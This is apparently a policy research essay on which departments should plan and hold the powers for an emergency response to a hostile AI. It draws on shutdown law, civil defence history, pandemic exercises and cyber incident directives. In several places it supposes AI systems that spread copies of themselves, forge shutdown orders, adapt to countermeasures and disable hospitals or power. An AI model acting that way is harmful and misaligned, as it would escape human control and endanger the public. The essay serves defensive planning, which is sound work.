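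The government instead tabled an amendment on 19 October meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed regulations and consultation are to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the new clause as much broader. Officials could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems or make them run tests, and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the law if a British power company or data centre used its model.

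Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, whose developers might delay releasing them in Britain. She cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. This dependence also limits Britain's power to shut models down. A minister could close a data centre in Slough but could not stop a developer in California from running its model there without the agreement of the company or the American government.

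If Parliament accepted the government's clause, it would meet the centre's request for information better than its request for emergency control, while Sobel's amendment would better meet the request for emergency control. Neither would settle which department should write the plan, because "secretary of state" in British law can mean any minister with that title. Ofcom has a claim to part of the work because of data centres, but the AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. Somebody would have to make sure that the minister heard from people who understood the model before signing the order.

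### Cutting communications

In the United States, the president has the broadest power to cut communications. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations and other transmitters after proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. The power covers communications by wire only if there is a war or a threat of war. Congress added the power over wires soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with telephone and telegraph companies in mind.

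An attack by an AI that no state directed might therefore justify closing mobile networks but not the cables that carry most internet traffic. A president could argue that the attack amounted to a threat of war, and a court might hesitate to overrule him during the emergency. But it would be a bad argument to make up at the last moment, because calling the event a war could alarm a country that had nothing to do with it. Section 706 is a reason for the centre of government to do the planning, although an internet shutdown would be so hard to carry out and so harmful that the president should rarely want one.

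The Department of Homeland Security has a more modest procedure for mobile networks, Standard Operating Procedure 303. After the London bombings of July 2005, the authorities cut mobile service in several New York tunnels because they feared that someone might set off a bomb by phone. The cuts were poorly coordinated, so an advisory committee of telecommunications executives recommended a single process, and the government adopted one in 2006.

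A senior state homeland security official, or the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre, decides a shutdown is needed and contacts the National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with telephone companies. The office confirms the request is genuine and asks questions to check that a shutdown is necessary. It then tells the companies in the affected area to cut service. When the danger has passed, it follows a similar process to restore the network. A shutdown can cover a single place, such as a tunnel, or a whole metropolitan area.

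The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, requested the document in 2012 to learn the questions officials ask and the legal basis for a shutdown. It sued when the department refused to release most of the text. Public concern had grown after San Francisco's transit system cut mobile service in some stations in August 2011 to disrupt a protest, although it had not used the federal procedure. A district judge ordered the department to release the text, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, accepting that disclosure could endanger lives. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

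Procedure 303 shows that a civil agency can hold a plan for shutting down private networks. The companies keep control of the equipment, and the agency gives them one trusted source for shutdown orders, so they do not have to guess whether an order is genuine. Planners could use the same arrangement with cloud companies. A hostile AI might try to forge an order, so officials would have to confirm each one over a channel the AI could not reach.

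The procedure organises a shutdown but does not clearly give anyone the legal power to force an unwilling company to take part. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the questions would prevent an unnecessary shutdown.

### Troops at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce the law inside the United States unless the Constitution or Congress has allowed it. Soldiers can still deliver generators or fly in engineers under the act, but it might stop them from entering a private data centre and seizing its servers, because that looks like police work. The government could argue that the soldiers were defending the country against an attack, but that argument would be weaker if the servers belonged to an American company whose product had malfunctioned.

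The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It lets the president send troops at a state's request, or on his own decision if rebellion or violence prevents ordinary law enforcement. Congress wrote the act with people in mind, and it requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse and go home before he uses the troops. Such an order would have no effect on software. The act could still matter if people rioted during a long blackout or tried to stop engineers from disconnecting a system, but planners should treat those events separately from the AI.

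In most domestic emergencies, troops follow the rules for military support to civil authorities. A civil agency asks for help, and the Pentagon considers whether the request is legal, what it would cost and whether it would leave the forces unprepared for other duties. The soldiers stay under military command, but the civil agency leads the response. A local commander can act immediately to save lives when there is no time to get approval.

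The law therefore clearly favours having civilian bodies lead the response at home. Defence ministries could plan to protect their own networks and to support other bodies, but a plan that began with soldiers closing commercial data centres would probably be challenged in court. The law allows enough military help for most response tasks, so the threat from hostile or uncontrolled AI seems a poor reason to weaken the limits on using troops at home.

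### Force abroad

If copies of a hostile AI were running in another country, the simplest lawful course would be to ask that country's government to disconnect them or to let someone else do so. The government's consent would remove most of the legal problem. The situation is harder if the government refuses, does not answer, or cannot find the machines.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers commonly judge whether a cyberattack qualifies by its scale and effects. An AI that killed many people by disabling hospitals might meet that standard, while the theft of code from Hugging Face clearly would not. An AI that had copied itself widely but not yet done any harm would not have made an armed attack either, although that would be the best time to remove it.

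Governments also disagree about whether an attack must come from a state. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice linked Article 51 to attacks by one state against another. Since the September 2001 attacks, the United States and several other countries have argued that they may also act against terrorist groups in countries that are unwilling or unable to stop them. Other governments reject this view.

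Supporters of the broader view could extend it to an AI that no state directs. Article 51 does not say who must carry out the attack, and the victims need protection whatever the cause. But a terrorist group consists of people with a shared purpose, and a malfunctioning program may be closer to a cross-border accident, to which states do not normally respond with force. Even under the broader view, force would have to be necessary, so a missile or a destructive cyberattack would be very hard to justify if the host government could switch off the machines within an hour.

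These rules favour having diplomats and technical officials contact the foreign government first, with military or intelligence cyber units acting only if that fails. The head of government would have to approve any such action. A defence ministry could prepare the operation, but it should not decide alone whether the foreign government has had enough time to respond. Agreeing beforehand on whom to call and how quickly each side would disconnect a rogue system would help more than a creative interpretation of Article 51 of the UN Charter.

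### Whether the law should decide who plans

Existing law would divide the American plan among the Commerce Department, Homeland Security, the White House and the Pentagon. That division mostly reflects older problems, such as chip exports and bombs triggered by phone, so it is weak evidence about who would handle a hostile AI well. Congress can move a power to another department much faster than a department can build expertise or contacts.

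Some of the limits, however, reflect a judgement about who should hold a power. Congress restricted the domestic use of troops because it did not want soldiers enforcing civil law, and that reason applies equally to AI. A government should keep such limits and plan around them. Where a power has simply ended up with an unsuitable body, as with export controls, the government should change the law.

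Legislators need not give every power to the body that writes the plan. A planner in CISA could prepare an order for the commerce secretary to sign, if their two departments had agreed on the evidence required and practised reaching the secretary at night. This would fail if the planner learned only during the emergency that the secretary's lawyers thought the order illegal. The White House task force is due to advise on the response to AI incidents (Wasinger and Yang, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, 2026), and its report could usefully list the missing powers.

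### Broad powers and narrow ones

Civil libertarians have good reasons to fear a general power to shut down computers and networks. Cutting a mobile network stops people from calling ambulances and organising protests. A government could also use an AI emergency to punish a company it disliked. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to apply the June controls to other models with similar cyber abilities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

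Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He doubts that the government could act quickly enough, and fears that companies would build the required switch and then stop trying to be safer than their competitors.

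Supporters of such laws can reply that the government will act in an emergency whether or not Congress has given it a suitable power. In June it shut down two models with a letter that set no standards, ten days after the president signed an order making the vetting of new models voluntary, as Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* points out. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models if the process is fair, clear and based on technical facts.

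The reply is persuasive about improvised powers, but a law passed in advance can also be too broad. The American bill could allow an emergency order just because an AI pursued a goal its developer never intended, which might describe many ordinary software faults. A safer test would require evidence of serious danger and a finding that the operator could not or would not stop the system. The order should expire within days unless a court or legislature renewed it, and technical experts outside the department should review the evidence before then. These limits would not fully answer Thierer's point about speed, but officials would lose less time arguing over their authority.

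Britain's experience before and during the Second World War supports both sides. On 24 August 1939 Parliament passed a law that gave the government very broad powers. Mason (2026) reports in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that by the end of the war officials had used it to make 377 regulations, on matters as different as the price of bacon in Northern Ireland and the death penalty for looting. The government had also prepared a War Book, which set out what each department should do when war came. Its planners assumed that people who had never worked with the book could follow it in an emergency, but Ronald Wells, a Home Office official at the time, concluded that this assumption was wrong.

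## Can one department hold the task: civil defence and pandemic planning

If several departments share the powers in a plan, an urgent order may have to wait for another department's lawyers. A government could try to avoid this delay by making one department responsible for the whole plan. That department would have its own budget and staff, and would clearly be accountable if no plan existed. But it might plan mainly for the parts of the problem it understood, while other departments stopped thinking about the rest.

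The United States has tried putting one department in charge of civil defence, the protection of the public against enemy attack, and has moved the responsibility several times. Britain and the United States had also put their health departments in charge of pandemic planning before Covid-19.

### The civilian years, 1951 to 1961

After the Second World War, two planning groups in the American defence establishment recommended a civilian-led civil defence agency inside the Defense Department. President Truman instead moved the planning to a civilian board in 1949, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961). In January 1951 he signed the Federal Civil Defense Act, which created a separate agency, the Federal Civil Defense Administration.

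The agency had a clear job but little money. Its first head, Millard Caldwell, asked Congress for $250 million to survey existing buildings and adapt them as shelters for about 15 million people, but Congress repeatedly refused. His successor, Val Peterson, agreed with the refusal because he thought large public shelters in cities would become deathtraps, and in 1954 he turned to evacuation.

In March of the same year, the United States tested a thermonuclear weapon at Bikini Atoll, and the fallout contaminated more than 7,000 square miles. The Atomic Energy Commission made no official announcement of this until February 1955. People who drove out of a city might now drive into the fallout, but Peterson still spent $12.8 million on survival plans that assumed evacuation. He began to propose shelters again only after the House committee criticised him sharply in 1956. When one body is responsible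 for a task, it can keep a mistaken plan for years, and in this case it took an outside critic with the power to hold hearings to change the plan. The episode also shows the risk of separating planning from expertise, since the people who understood the weapon worked for a different agency and were slow to publish what they knew.

Peterson's agency tried to share the work, and by the end of 1955 it had assigned 33 broad areas of responsibility to six departments and one other agency. The Office of Defense Mobilization, which planned the wartime economy, was also issuing its own orders. The House Committee on Government Operations found the assignments vague and poorly supervised, and neither Peterson's agency nor the Office had a master plan to measure progress against.

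President Eisenhower merged the two offices in 1958 and put the new Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization in the Executive Office of the President. He wanted one agency to decide, on his behalf, which department did what. It drafted nine executive orders for this purpose, but none reached him for signature. Its policy left most shelter construction to states and private owners, and Congress gave it $5 million over two years. By June 1961, 300 of the 935 planned model shelters were complete.

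This result counts against giving the plan to the centre of government. The office was as close to the president as an agency can be, yet the committee found that it "ranked low in official and public esteem". It had also grown to about 1,700 people, many of whom ran programmes although their job was to coordinate other departments.

### The Pentagon takes over

On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy told Congress that civil defence was a kind of insurance in case an enemy attacked irrationally, by miscalculation or by accident. He gave the shelter programme to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, saying that McNamara was already responsible for defending the continent. The House committee assumed that Kennedy also wanted to rescue the programme from an agency with low status and few achievements. The Pentagon had a huge budget, and Congress took it seriously.

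Officials then spent two months arguing about how much to transfer. The consulting firm McKinsey set out three options. The Pentagon could take part of the shelter programme, add related work such as attack warnings and communications, or take over everything to do with human survival. McKinsey warned that the last option might extend the military's authority too far, and that commanders busy with military aims might neglect civil defence. The Pentagon's lawyers worried about putting officers in charge of dealings with governors and mayors. McNamara insisted that any job he was given be broad enough to make him clearly responsible for it.

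He got most of what he wanted. Kennedy's order of 20 July made him responsible for shelters, warnings, communications and emergency help to states after an attack, and about 1,000 staff moved to his department. A civilian assistant secretary was to run the programme. Even this transfer did not put all of civil defence in one department, because the departments of agriculture and health received the food and medical stockpiles.

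The rest of the old agency became the Office of Emergency Planning, according to the Office of the Federal Register. It was to advise the president on the whole programme. The House committee pointed out that planning offices far from the work tend to produce paperwork and have only "nuisance" value for the agencies that spend the money.

The move to the Pentagon brought civil defence much more money. Kennedy requested $207.6 million for the Pentagon's civil defence work in the first year, and the committee reported that Congress had appropriated four times as much for civil defence as in fiscal 1960. The largest item was $93 million to find and mark shelter space in existing buildings. Within a few years, surveyors had found room for more than 100 million people, a more concrete result than any earlier civil defence programme had produced.

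But the survey the Pentagon paid for followed a civilian plan that was ten years old. Caldwell had proposed it in 1951, and 56 cities had started surveys by 1953. Even the House committee, which strongly supported Kennedy's programme, saw "no radical departure in civil defense doctrine or concept". It is also hard to say how much of the money came because of the Pentagon, since Kennedy requested it during the Berlin crisis and had appealed to the public on television.

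Planning stayed weak for relief work, where the armed forces seemed to have most to offer. Commanders had to prepare for it without knowing whether any of their units would be available after an attack, because fighting the enemy came first. The extra money didn't last. Congress refused most of the much larger sum that Kennedy wanted for the following year. In 1964 the Pentagon moved the programme down from the defence secretary's office to the Army.

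During the military years, civil defence therefore gained one very useful inventory and, for a time, more money, but there is little sign that its plans improved. A defence ministry that took over planning for hostile AI might likewise pay quickly for a survey of data centres and the hospitals that depend on them. It is less certain that its cyber units could help those hospitals if the same AI were also attacking military networks.

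### FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security

By the 1970s, state governors were complaining that they had to deal with a confusing number of federal offices after every disaster. President Carter created FEMA in 1979 so that they could deal with a single agency. It combined the Pentagon's civil defence agency with offices for disaster relief, fire prevention and flood insurance.

Combining civil defence and disaster planning made sense because the same people and equipment are useful in a war and in a flood. Roberts (2014), in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*, notes that the drills and agencies of the civil defence period were already also used for floods, fires and hurricanes. Historians tend to miss this because they usually judge these programmes by how poorly they would have protected the country against attack.

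FEMA, the merged agency, still had to choose which threat to put first. In 1982 President Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years on civil defence, much of it for evacuating cities, an approach that had looked mistaken in the 1950s. Congress funded only part of the plan. FEMA was then heavily criticised for its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Under a new director, James Lee Witt, it put natural disasters first and performed noticeably better for the rest of the decade. Its legal duties were much the same as before, which suggests that its leaders' priorities mattered at least as much as its structure.

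After the attacks of September 2001, Congress wanted one department to be responsible for protecting the country. In 2003 FEMA became one of 22 agencies in the new Department of Homeland Security. In August 2005 the department had to respond to Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,000 people. In its review of the response, the White House called on the department and its partners to revise existing plans and establish "a clear, accountable process" for preparedness, so creating the department had evidently not been enough to produce one.

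Roberts notes that civil defence organisations did more than today's homeland security programmes to train volunteers and teach the public about fires and floods. Critics say the newer programmes put terrorism first and give natural hazards little attention. After Katrina, Congress partly reversed the 2003 changes with a 2006 law that returned some preparedness work to FEMA and limited the Department of Homeland Security's freedom to reorganise the agency.

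A department responsible for many threats will give most attention to the one its leaders fear most, and that may change after the next disaster. An AI plan inside Homeland Security could be neglected for years and then suddenly receive more money than its staff could sensibly spend. Each reorganisation since 1958 also took up the time of officials who were supposed to be writing plans, and some of the people who knew the old plans left.

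### The British War Book

Before the Second World War, Britain instead had a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence maintain the War Book as a whole, while every department had a detailed manual for its own part. Mason says these manuals contained checklists, staff rosters and step-by-step instructions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing. Officials also prepared new bodies in advance. The Ministry of Economic Warfare, for example, existed in shadow form and became a full ministry when war began.

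The arrangement avoided some of the trouble that Peterson's agency had in the 1950s. A department with its own manual could hardly claim that someone else was handling evacuation, and a committee that saw every manual could notice if two of them relied on the same trains. The departments also wrote for conditions they knew. In the 1950s, two competing offices had issued the American assignments, and the American departments took them lightly.

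But Ronald Wells of the Home Office saw that newcomers found the book hard to use. Ministers had trouble with it too because, according to Mason, they could not manage the measures without knowing in detail how each depended on the others. This would be a serious weakness in an AI emergency, when a minister might order a network disconnected without knowing that the order to start the hospitals' backup generators was supposed to travel over it.

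The government stopped maintaining a War Book in 2004. In April 2026 the head of the armed forces, Sir Richard Knighton, confirmed that officials were writing a new one for "modern society and modern infrastructure". Mason thinks this will be harder than it was in the 1930s. Officials then had an unbroken series of books since 1911, emergency powers already in law, and memories of using such powers in the previous war. Today's officials have to prepare new powers and wartime bodies along with the book, and the government does not plan to introduce its Defence Readiness Bill until 2027. Mason accepts that the plan will be secret, but he wants a public debate about its principles.

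He also doubts that Britain would get another warning like the last days of peace in August 1939, when officials had time to put the book into effect. He has hostile states in mind, which might start with disinformation and sabotage long before open war. An AI system spreading in secret could leave even less time, so a modern book would need some steps that people on duty could take before any minister declared an emergency.

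The War Book is only moderately good evidence for shared ownership. Britain entered the war in 1939 with a plan and the powers to carry it out, which is more than American civil defence officials achieved in the 1950s. But British planners knew roughly who the enemy would be and had years to prepare. Departments owned their entries, but somebody also owned the book as a whole, and it is hard to tell how much each arrangement contributed to the success.

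### Crimson Contagion

Pandemic planning gives a more direct test, because a pandemic actually occurred. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. HHS staff rehearsed alone in January, Chicago and Illinois joined an exercise in April, and federal agencies met the participating states and the National Security Council in May. The main exercise, which also included companies and charities, ran from 13 to 16 August (City of Chicago, 2019).

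In the scenario, tourists spread a new H7N9 influenza virus from China. HuffPost reported that a pandemic was declared 47 days after the first outbreak. By then, planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*.

HHS was officially the lead agency in the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise, but participants did not know what that meant. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020) attribute part of the problem to two federal plans, a 2017 annex on biological incidents and a 2018 crisis plan for pandemics, neither of which explained how the federal government would organise itself with HHS in the lead. Pulse Uganda reports that agencies competed over who was in charge, while state officials and hospitals struggled to find out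 what equipment was in the stockpile.

HHS also found that the federal government had too few sources of funds to use in a severe influenza pandemic, and it was unclear whether states could spend existing federal grants on the response. A lead agency that cannot pay for a response has to persuade others to pay, which takes time even if nobody disputes its authority.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) reports that, after some technical trouble, a conference line let federal agencies agree on public messages, and that state press officers found a similar line useful. People coordinated well where they had a specific task and an obvious way to reach one another. An AI plan could easily include such a line, provided it did not depend on a network the AI might control.

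HHS had drafted the findings by October 2019, about three months before the first known American case of Covid-19, but the draft was not for public release. HHS released its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) only in September 2020, in response to a freedom of information request made that May. Hospitals that had not taken part in the exercise could have used the warning about supplies much earlier.

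### The change of lead in March 2020

HHS led the federal response to Covid-19 at first, with FEMA in support. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, and within a week the White House task force told FEMA to take over. The change made sense for logistics, since the country urgently needed masks and ventilators and FEMA had regional offices and long experience of moving supplies. But FEMA had no comparable knowledge of infectious disease and still relied on HHS for it. Officials had to work out the new arrangement while states were bidding against one another for equipment.

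Official reviews did not conclude that a different department would have solved the problem. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the Department of Health and Human Services' (HHS) leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk programmes. The office had been finding weaknesses for more than a decade, including unclear roles for the other bodies involved, and HHS had been the lead agency for most of that time.

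The British inquiry into Covid-19 went further. Its first report, in July 2024, recommended abandoning the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole country and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. Under that model the health department had been responsible for pandemic planning, and the inquiry found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, one caused by influenza. After the report, the government kept lead departments but gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role.

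Covid-19 is good evidence that a health department can't plan alone for an event that closes schools and empties supermarkets. It is weaker evidence against putting any single department in charge, because a better-funded one with clear authority over the others might have done well. Neither country had given its health department that authority. A hostile AI could cause a similar change in which department leads if it began as a problem for its developer and a few model testers and then cut off a region's electricity. Planners should decide beforehand what would trigger the change and which duties each body would keep afterwards.

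### How far the comparison goes

Civil defence planners had a named enemy whose weapons the government could count, so they could estimate which cities were at risk. In a nuclear war, the government would probably have known who had attacked. A virus evolves, but it can't deliberately exploit weaknesses in a hospital's plan. A hostile AI might have no known sender and still adapt to whatever people did to stop it, a combination that neither civil defence nor pandemic planners had to deal with.

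A shelter sign or a stock of masks stays useful after everyone knows about it, but a method of searching for copies of an AI may stop working once the AI learns of it. A department that took years to abandon evacuation would be far too slow against an opponent that can adapt in this way. This strengthens the case for having model testers write the technical parts of the plan.

The lessons about institutions probably transfer better, because they concern officials and legislatures. Congress funded civil defence when the president and the public were frightened, but it lost interest afterwards, and there is no reason to expect it to treat an AI plan differently. Naming a lead department without saying how others should work with it caused trouble in an influenza exercise, and would presumably cause trouble in an AI plan too.

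No nuclear attack has tested the American civil defence plans, so historians can compare budgets and shelter spaces but not lives saved. Covid-19 did test the pandemic plans, but slowly. The United States had about two months between its first known case and the change of lead agency, whereas officials might have only a weekend in an AI incident.

### What would count as evidence

The case for giving the task to one department would be stronger if that department revised its plan soon after the threat changed. For AI, a reviewer could check how long the department took to respond when a new model did something its planners had assumed was impossible. The department should also keep its budget through a year without incidents and a change of president or prime minister. The Pentagon could not sustain its civil defence budget for two years, while the War Book lasted through decades of changing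 governments with no single department in charge of it.

Exercises could compare the two arrangements. One group of officials would work under a department with authority over the whole response, and a similar group under a committee whose members were each responsible for part of the plan. Observers would count the tasks that nobody took on and the tasks that two departments tried to do at once. If the first group had fewer of both, that would be a strong argument for a single department. The argument would be weaker if the group did well only on tasks that the department handled every day.

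The case for a single owner would be weaker if other departments let their own knowledge lapse because they assumed the owner was handling the problem. An auditor could check for this without an exercise by asking each department separately what it would do in the first six hours of an AI emergency, whose order it would wait for, and whom it would call. If the departments all knew which agency was in the lead but gave conflicting answers, the government would have repeated the mistake HHS found in August 2019.

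## Can the task be divided: terrorism, cyber attacks and asteroids

A government that doubts whether one department can run the whole response could split the work by task and name a lead agency for each part. Police would look for the source of an attack while an emergency agency helped the people harmed, and neither would have to learn the other's job. Conflicts are likely where the tasks overlap. Two lead agencies may want the same aircraft or disagree about when to restart a server, and each can fairly claim to be following its orders.

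The United States has tried dividing responsibility for terrorism, cyberattacks and asteroids among government bodies. It abandoned the division for terrorism in 2003, at least on paper, and adopted a similar one for cyberattacks in 2016.

### Terrorism: the FBI and FEMA

President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 39 on 21 June 1995, two months after the Oklahoma City bombing. The directive, *U.S. Policy on Counterterrorism* (White House, 1995), put the FBI in charge of the response to terrorist incidents inside the United States. FEMA had to ensure that federal and state plans could deal with the consequences for the public. FEMA supported the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, until the attorney general transferred the lead to FEMA.

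FEMA's *Terrorism Incident Annex to the Federal Response Plan* (1997) describes how the work of dealing with terrorism was meant to be divided. Crisis management meant preventing or ending an act of terrorism. It was mostly police work, and the law gave the federal government primary authority over it. The states had primary authority over dealing with the consequences, with federal help if they needed it. The split therefore followed existing legal powers as well as skills.

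If the FBI learned of a threat before an attack, its local office would turn its command post into a joint operations centre. FEMA would send a senior official there, and another FEMA representative would run a group watching for police decisions that might affect relief work. Once harm was imminent, the president could order FEMA to begin relief, and the relief agencies would start moving out of the FBI's centre. If a bomb exploded without warning, the FBI and FEMA would both start work immediately.

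The planners expected friction between the FBI and FEMA. FBI reports contained sensitive police information, so FEMA staff with access to them had to pick out what relief workers needed to know and pass it on. If both agencies wanted the same scarce aircraft, their senior officials at the scene had to settle it immediately or get a decision from "higher authority". That would work if the two officials got on well or knew exactly whom to call for a decision.

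Clinton's directive also provided a sensible way to bring in rare expertise. The FBI could call in a Domestic Emergency Support Team made up of only the agencies the incident required, with separate modules for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The Energy Department supplied nuclear specialists but did not take over the investigation. A government could add an AI module, staffed by model testers from CAISI, without making CAISI a lead agency.

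A 1998 directive reaffirmed the division, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Decision Directive-62*. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 1999 or 2000, the opening speaker called the distinction "clear, necessary". The worry was that the Justice Department would blur it by taking over a Pentagon programme that trained local police officers and firefighters.

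### Why the 2003 directive dropped the distinction

After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration decided that the distinction did more harm than good. Its *National Strategy for Homeland Security*, published in July 2002, said there were at least five federal response plans, with "too many seams" between them. It argued that the response to any major incident has the same basic elements, so separate organisations for terrorism and natural disasters would duplicate one another. The administration wanted one plan for all hazards and a single federal coordinator at the scene who was responsible to the president.

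According to Domestic Preparedness, the attacks also showed that nobody clearly had the job of coordinating a large response when an incident did not qualify for a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law. A hostile AI might fall into this gap for its first few days if it had spread through many companies' computers but had not yet cut off anyone's water or power.

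President Bush signed the new directive on 28 February 2003. Under the White House's *Management of Domestic Incidents* (2003), the government treats crisis management and consequence management as "a single, integrated function". The homeland security secretary coordinates federal resources if any one of four conditions applies:

- Another federal agency asks for the secretary's help.
- State and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for federal help.
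- More than one federal agency has become substantially involved.
- The president tells the secretary to take charge.

These conditions would suit an AI emergency because officials could apply all of them without knowing its cause. The directive also required the new national plan to be unclassified, with any secret operational details in annexes. A government could split an AI plan the same way.

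Bush merged less than the directive's language suggests. The attorney general kept the lead in criminal investigations of terrorism, and the defence secretary kept command of any troops. The homeland security secretary could coordinate other departments but not take over their legal powers. White House assistants could coordinate policy but gained no authority to give departments orders. The FBI and the relief agencies still had separate jobs, and only the president had authority over both.

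A series of national drills called TOPOFF, short for "top officials", gives some evidence on both arrangements. The U.S. National Response Team's *TOPOFF 2 National Response Team Lessons Learned Report* found that separate operations centres had slowed decisions considerably, because they split up the staff who collected and assessed information. The FBI, FEMA, three counties, a city and a state each had a centre, so combining the two federal ones would still have left six.

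A later TOPOFF drill tested officials' knowledge of the new national plan, which was supposed to bring dozens of agencies under one leadership. Roy Pietro, who oversaw the review, still found that "it's not always clear who's in charge" and mentioned Hurricane Katrina as another example, according to American City & County's *TOPOFF exercise finds first responder communication gaps*.

The two drills can't be compared fairly, because the scenarios and places differed and the later participants were still learning the new plan. But the results give little reason to think that merging the two functions removed the confusion. The strongest argument against the 1995 arrangement is that it made the change of lead depend on a decision by the attorney general in the middle of an attack. A government can avoid that by letting both agencies work at the same time from the beginning.

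### Cyberattacks: three leads at once

President Obama did this for cyberattacks in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). Lisa Monaco, his homeland security adviser, said it would help answer a question she often heard from companies and citizens: "who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk, *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*).

The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) sets out three kinds of work that run at the same time. The FBI leads threat response, which includes investigating, identifying the attacker, linking related incidents and finding ways to disrupt the attack. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping victims protect and repair their systems and warning others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads intelligence support. A private company that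 is attacked looks after its own business, customers and legal duties.

Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* reproduces a message in which officials compared a cyberattack to arson and the asset responders to firefighters. The comparison is helpful because firefighters do not wait for the police to find the arsonist. It would fit a hostile AI less well if the AI were still inside the affected systems and moved in response to what the responders did.

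The directive defines a cyber incident by what happens to computers and networks, and the definition does not require a human attacker. Its introduction mentions malfunction and human error as well as malicious activity. Officials could therefore use the directive before they knew whether an AI system was working against its operators or had malfunctioned.

These lead agencies have a formal role only in a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. The agencies can then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which may include companies and state governments. Senior White House committees or the Cyber Response Group, a standing committee of agencies, can order one, and two participating agencies can request one. One also forms automatically if the incident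 affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the whole country.

The group coordinates its members, but each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless it agrees otherwise. Disputes go up to the Cyber Response Group. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) names the president's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, as that committee's chair. From there a dispute can go to the deputies of cabinet members, then to the cabinet members themselves and finally to the president. Every dispute can therefore reach somebody able to settle it, but this could take a day or more, and a fast-moving AI would keep acting in the meantime.

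### Whether PPD-41 is still in force

PPD-41 appears to be in force, although one of the offices it relies on no longer exists. A presidential directive normally remains valid under a new president until someone revokes or replaces it. In June 2026, President Trump reorganised the protection of the government's military, intelligence and other classified systems. The White House memorandum *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) rescinds two older directives by name, but not PPD-41, and rules out any implied change to other presidential directives.

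Officials also kept using the directive. In December 2024, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), a draft update of the 2016 plan, relied on the directive's structure. CISA's *Cyber Incident Response* page cited the directive in mid-2025 for the roles of federal agencies. A secret order could have changed the arrangement, but the public record contains no sign of one.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was supposed to lead intelligence support through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, but Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, closed the centre in 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026). ODNI considered it redundant because the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior officials, already monitored the same intelligence. The centre's work went to the council and another part of ODNI (6abc, *Gabbard to slash Director of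 National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*).

ODNI still leads this task, but FBI agents who had practised calling the old centre would need a new contact, and an assessment office may not be used to answering urgent calls at night. The Cipher Brief points out that Congress had funded the centre but never established it in law, which left lawmakers with fewer ways to change Gabbard's plan. When a division of labour exists only in presidential orders, one of the bodies involved can be removed in this way while the rest of the text stays the same.

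### Where other countries put their cyber agency

Countries that want one main body for civil cyber defence have disagreed about where to put it, much as they now disagree about AI. Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre in 2016 inside GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. George Osborne, then chancellor, had announced it the year before as a single point of contact for companies, which had faced a confusing collection of bodies. He wanted it to draw on GCHQ's secret expertise while having a public face. The arrangement gives defenders quick access to intelligence, but companies have to trust an organisation that also breaks into computers.

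Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has been under the interior ministry since it opened in 1991. The same ministry is responsible for civil protection, so its officials already work on keeping power and water running. It also oversees the federal police and domestic intelligence, which may want to use a software flaw that the cyber office wants fixed. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to make the cyber office more independent for this sort of reason, but the office remained under the ministry.

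France created its cyber agency, ANSSI, in 2009 under the Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister. This allows ANSSI to deal with every ministry without belonging to one. A 2018 government review of cyber defence supported France's separation of defensive work from intelligence and attack, partly because it would make companies more willing to accept the state's help. In 2025 the government gave the same secretariat a leading part in its new institute for evaluating AI, so the French testers are already close to the officials who coordinate national security.

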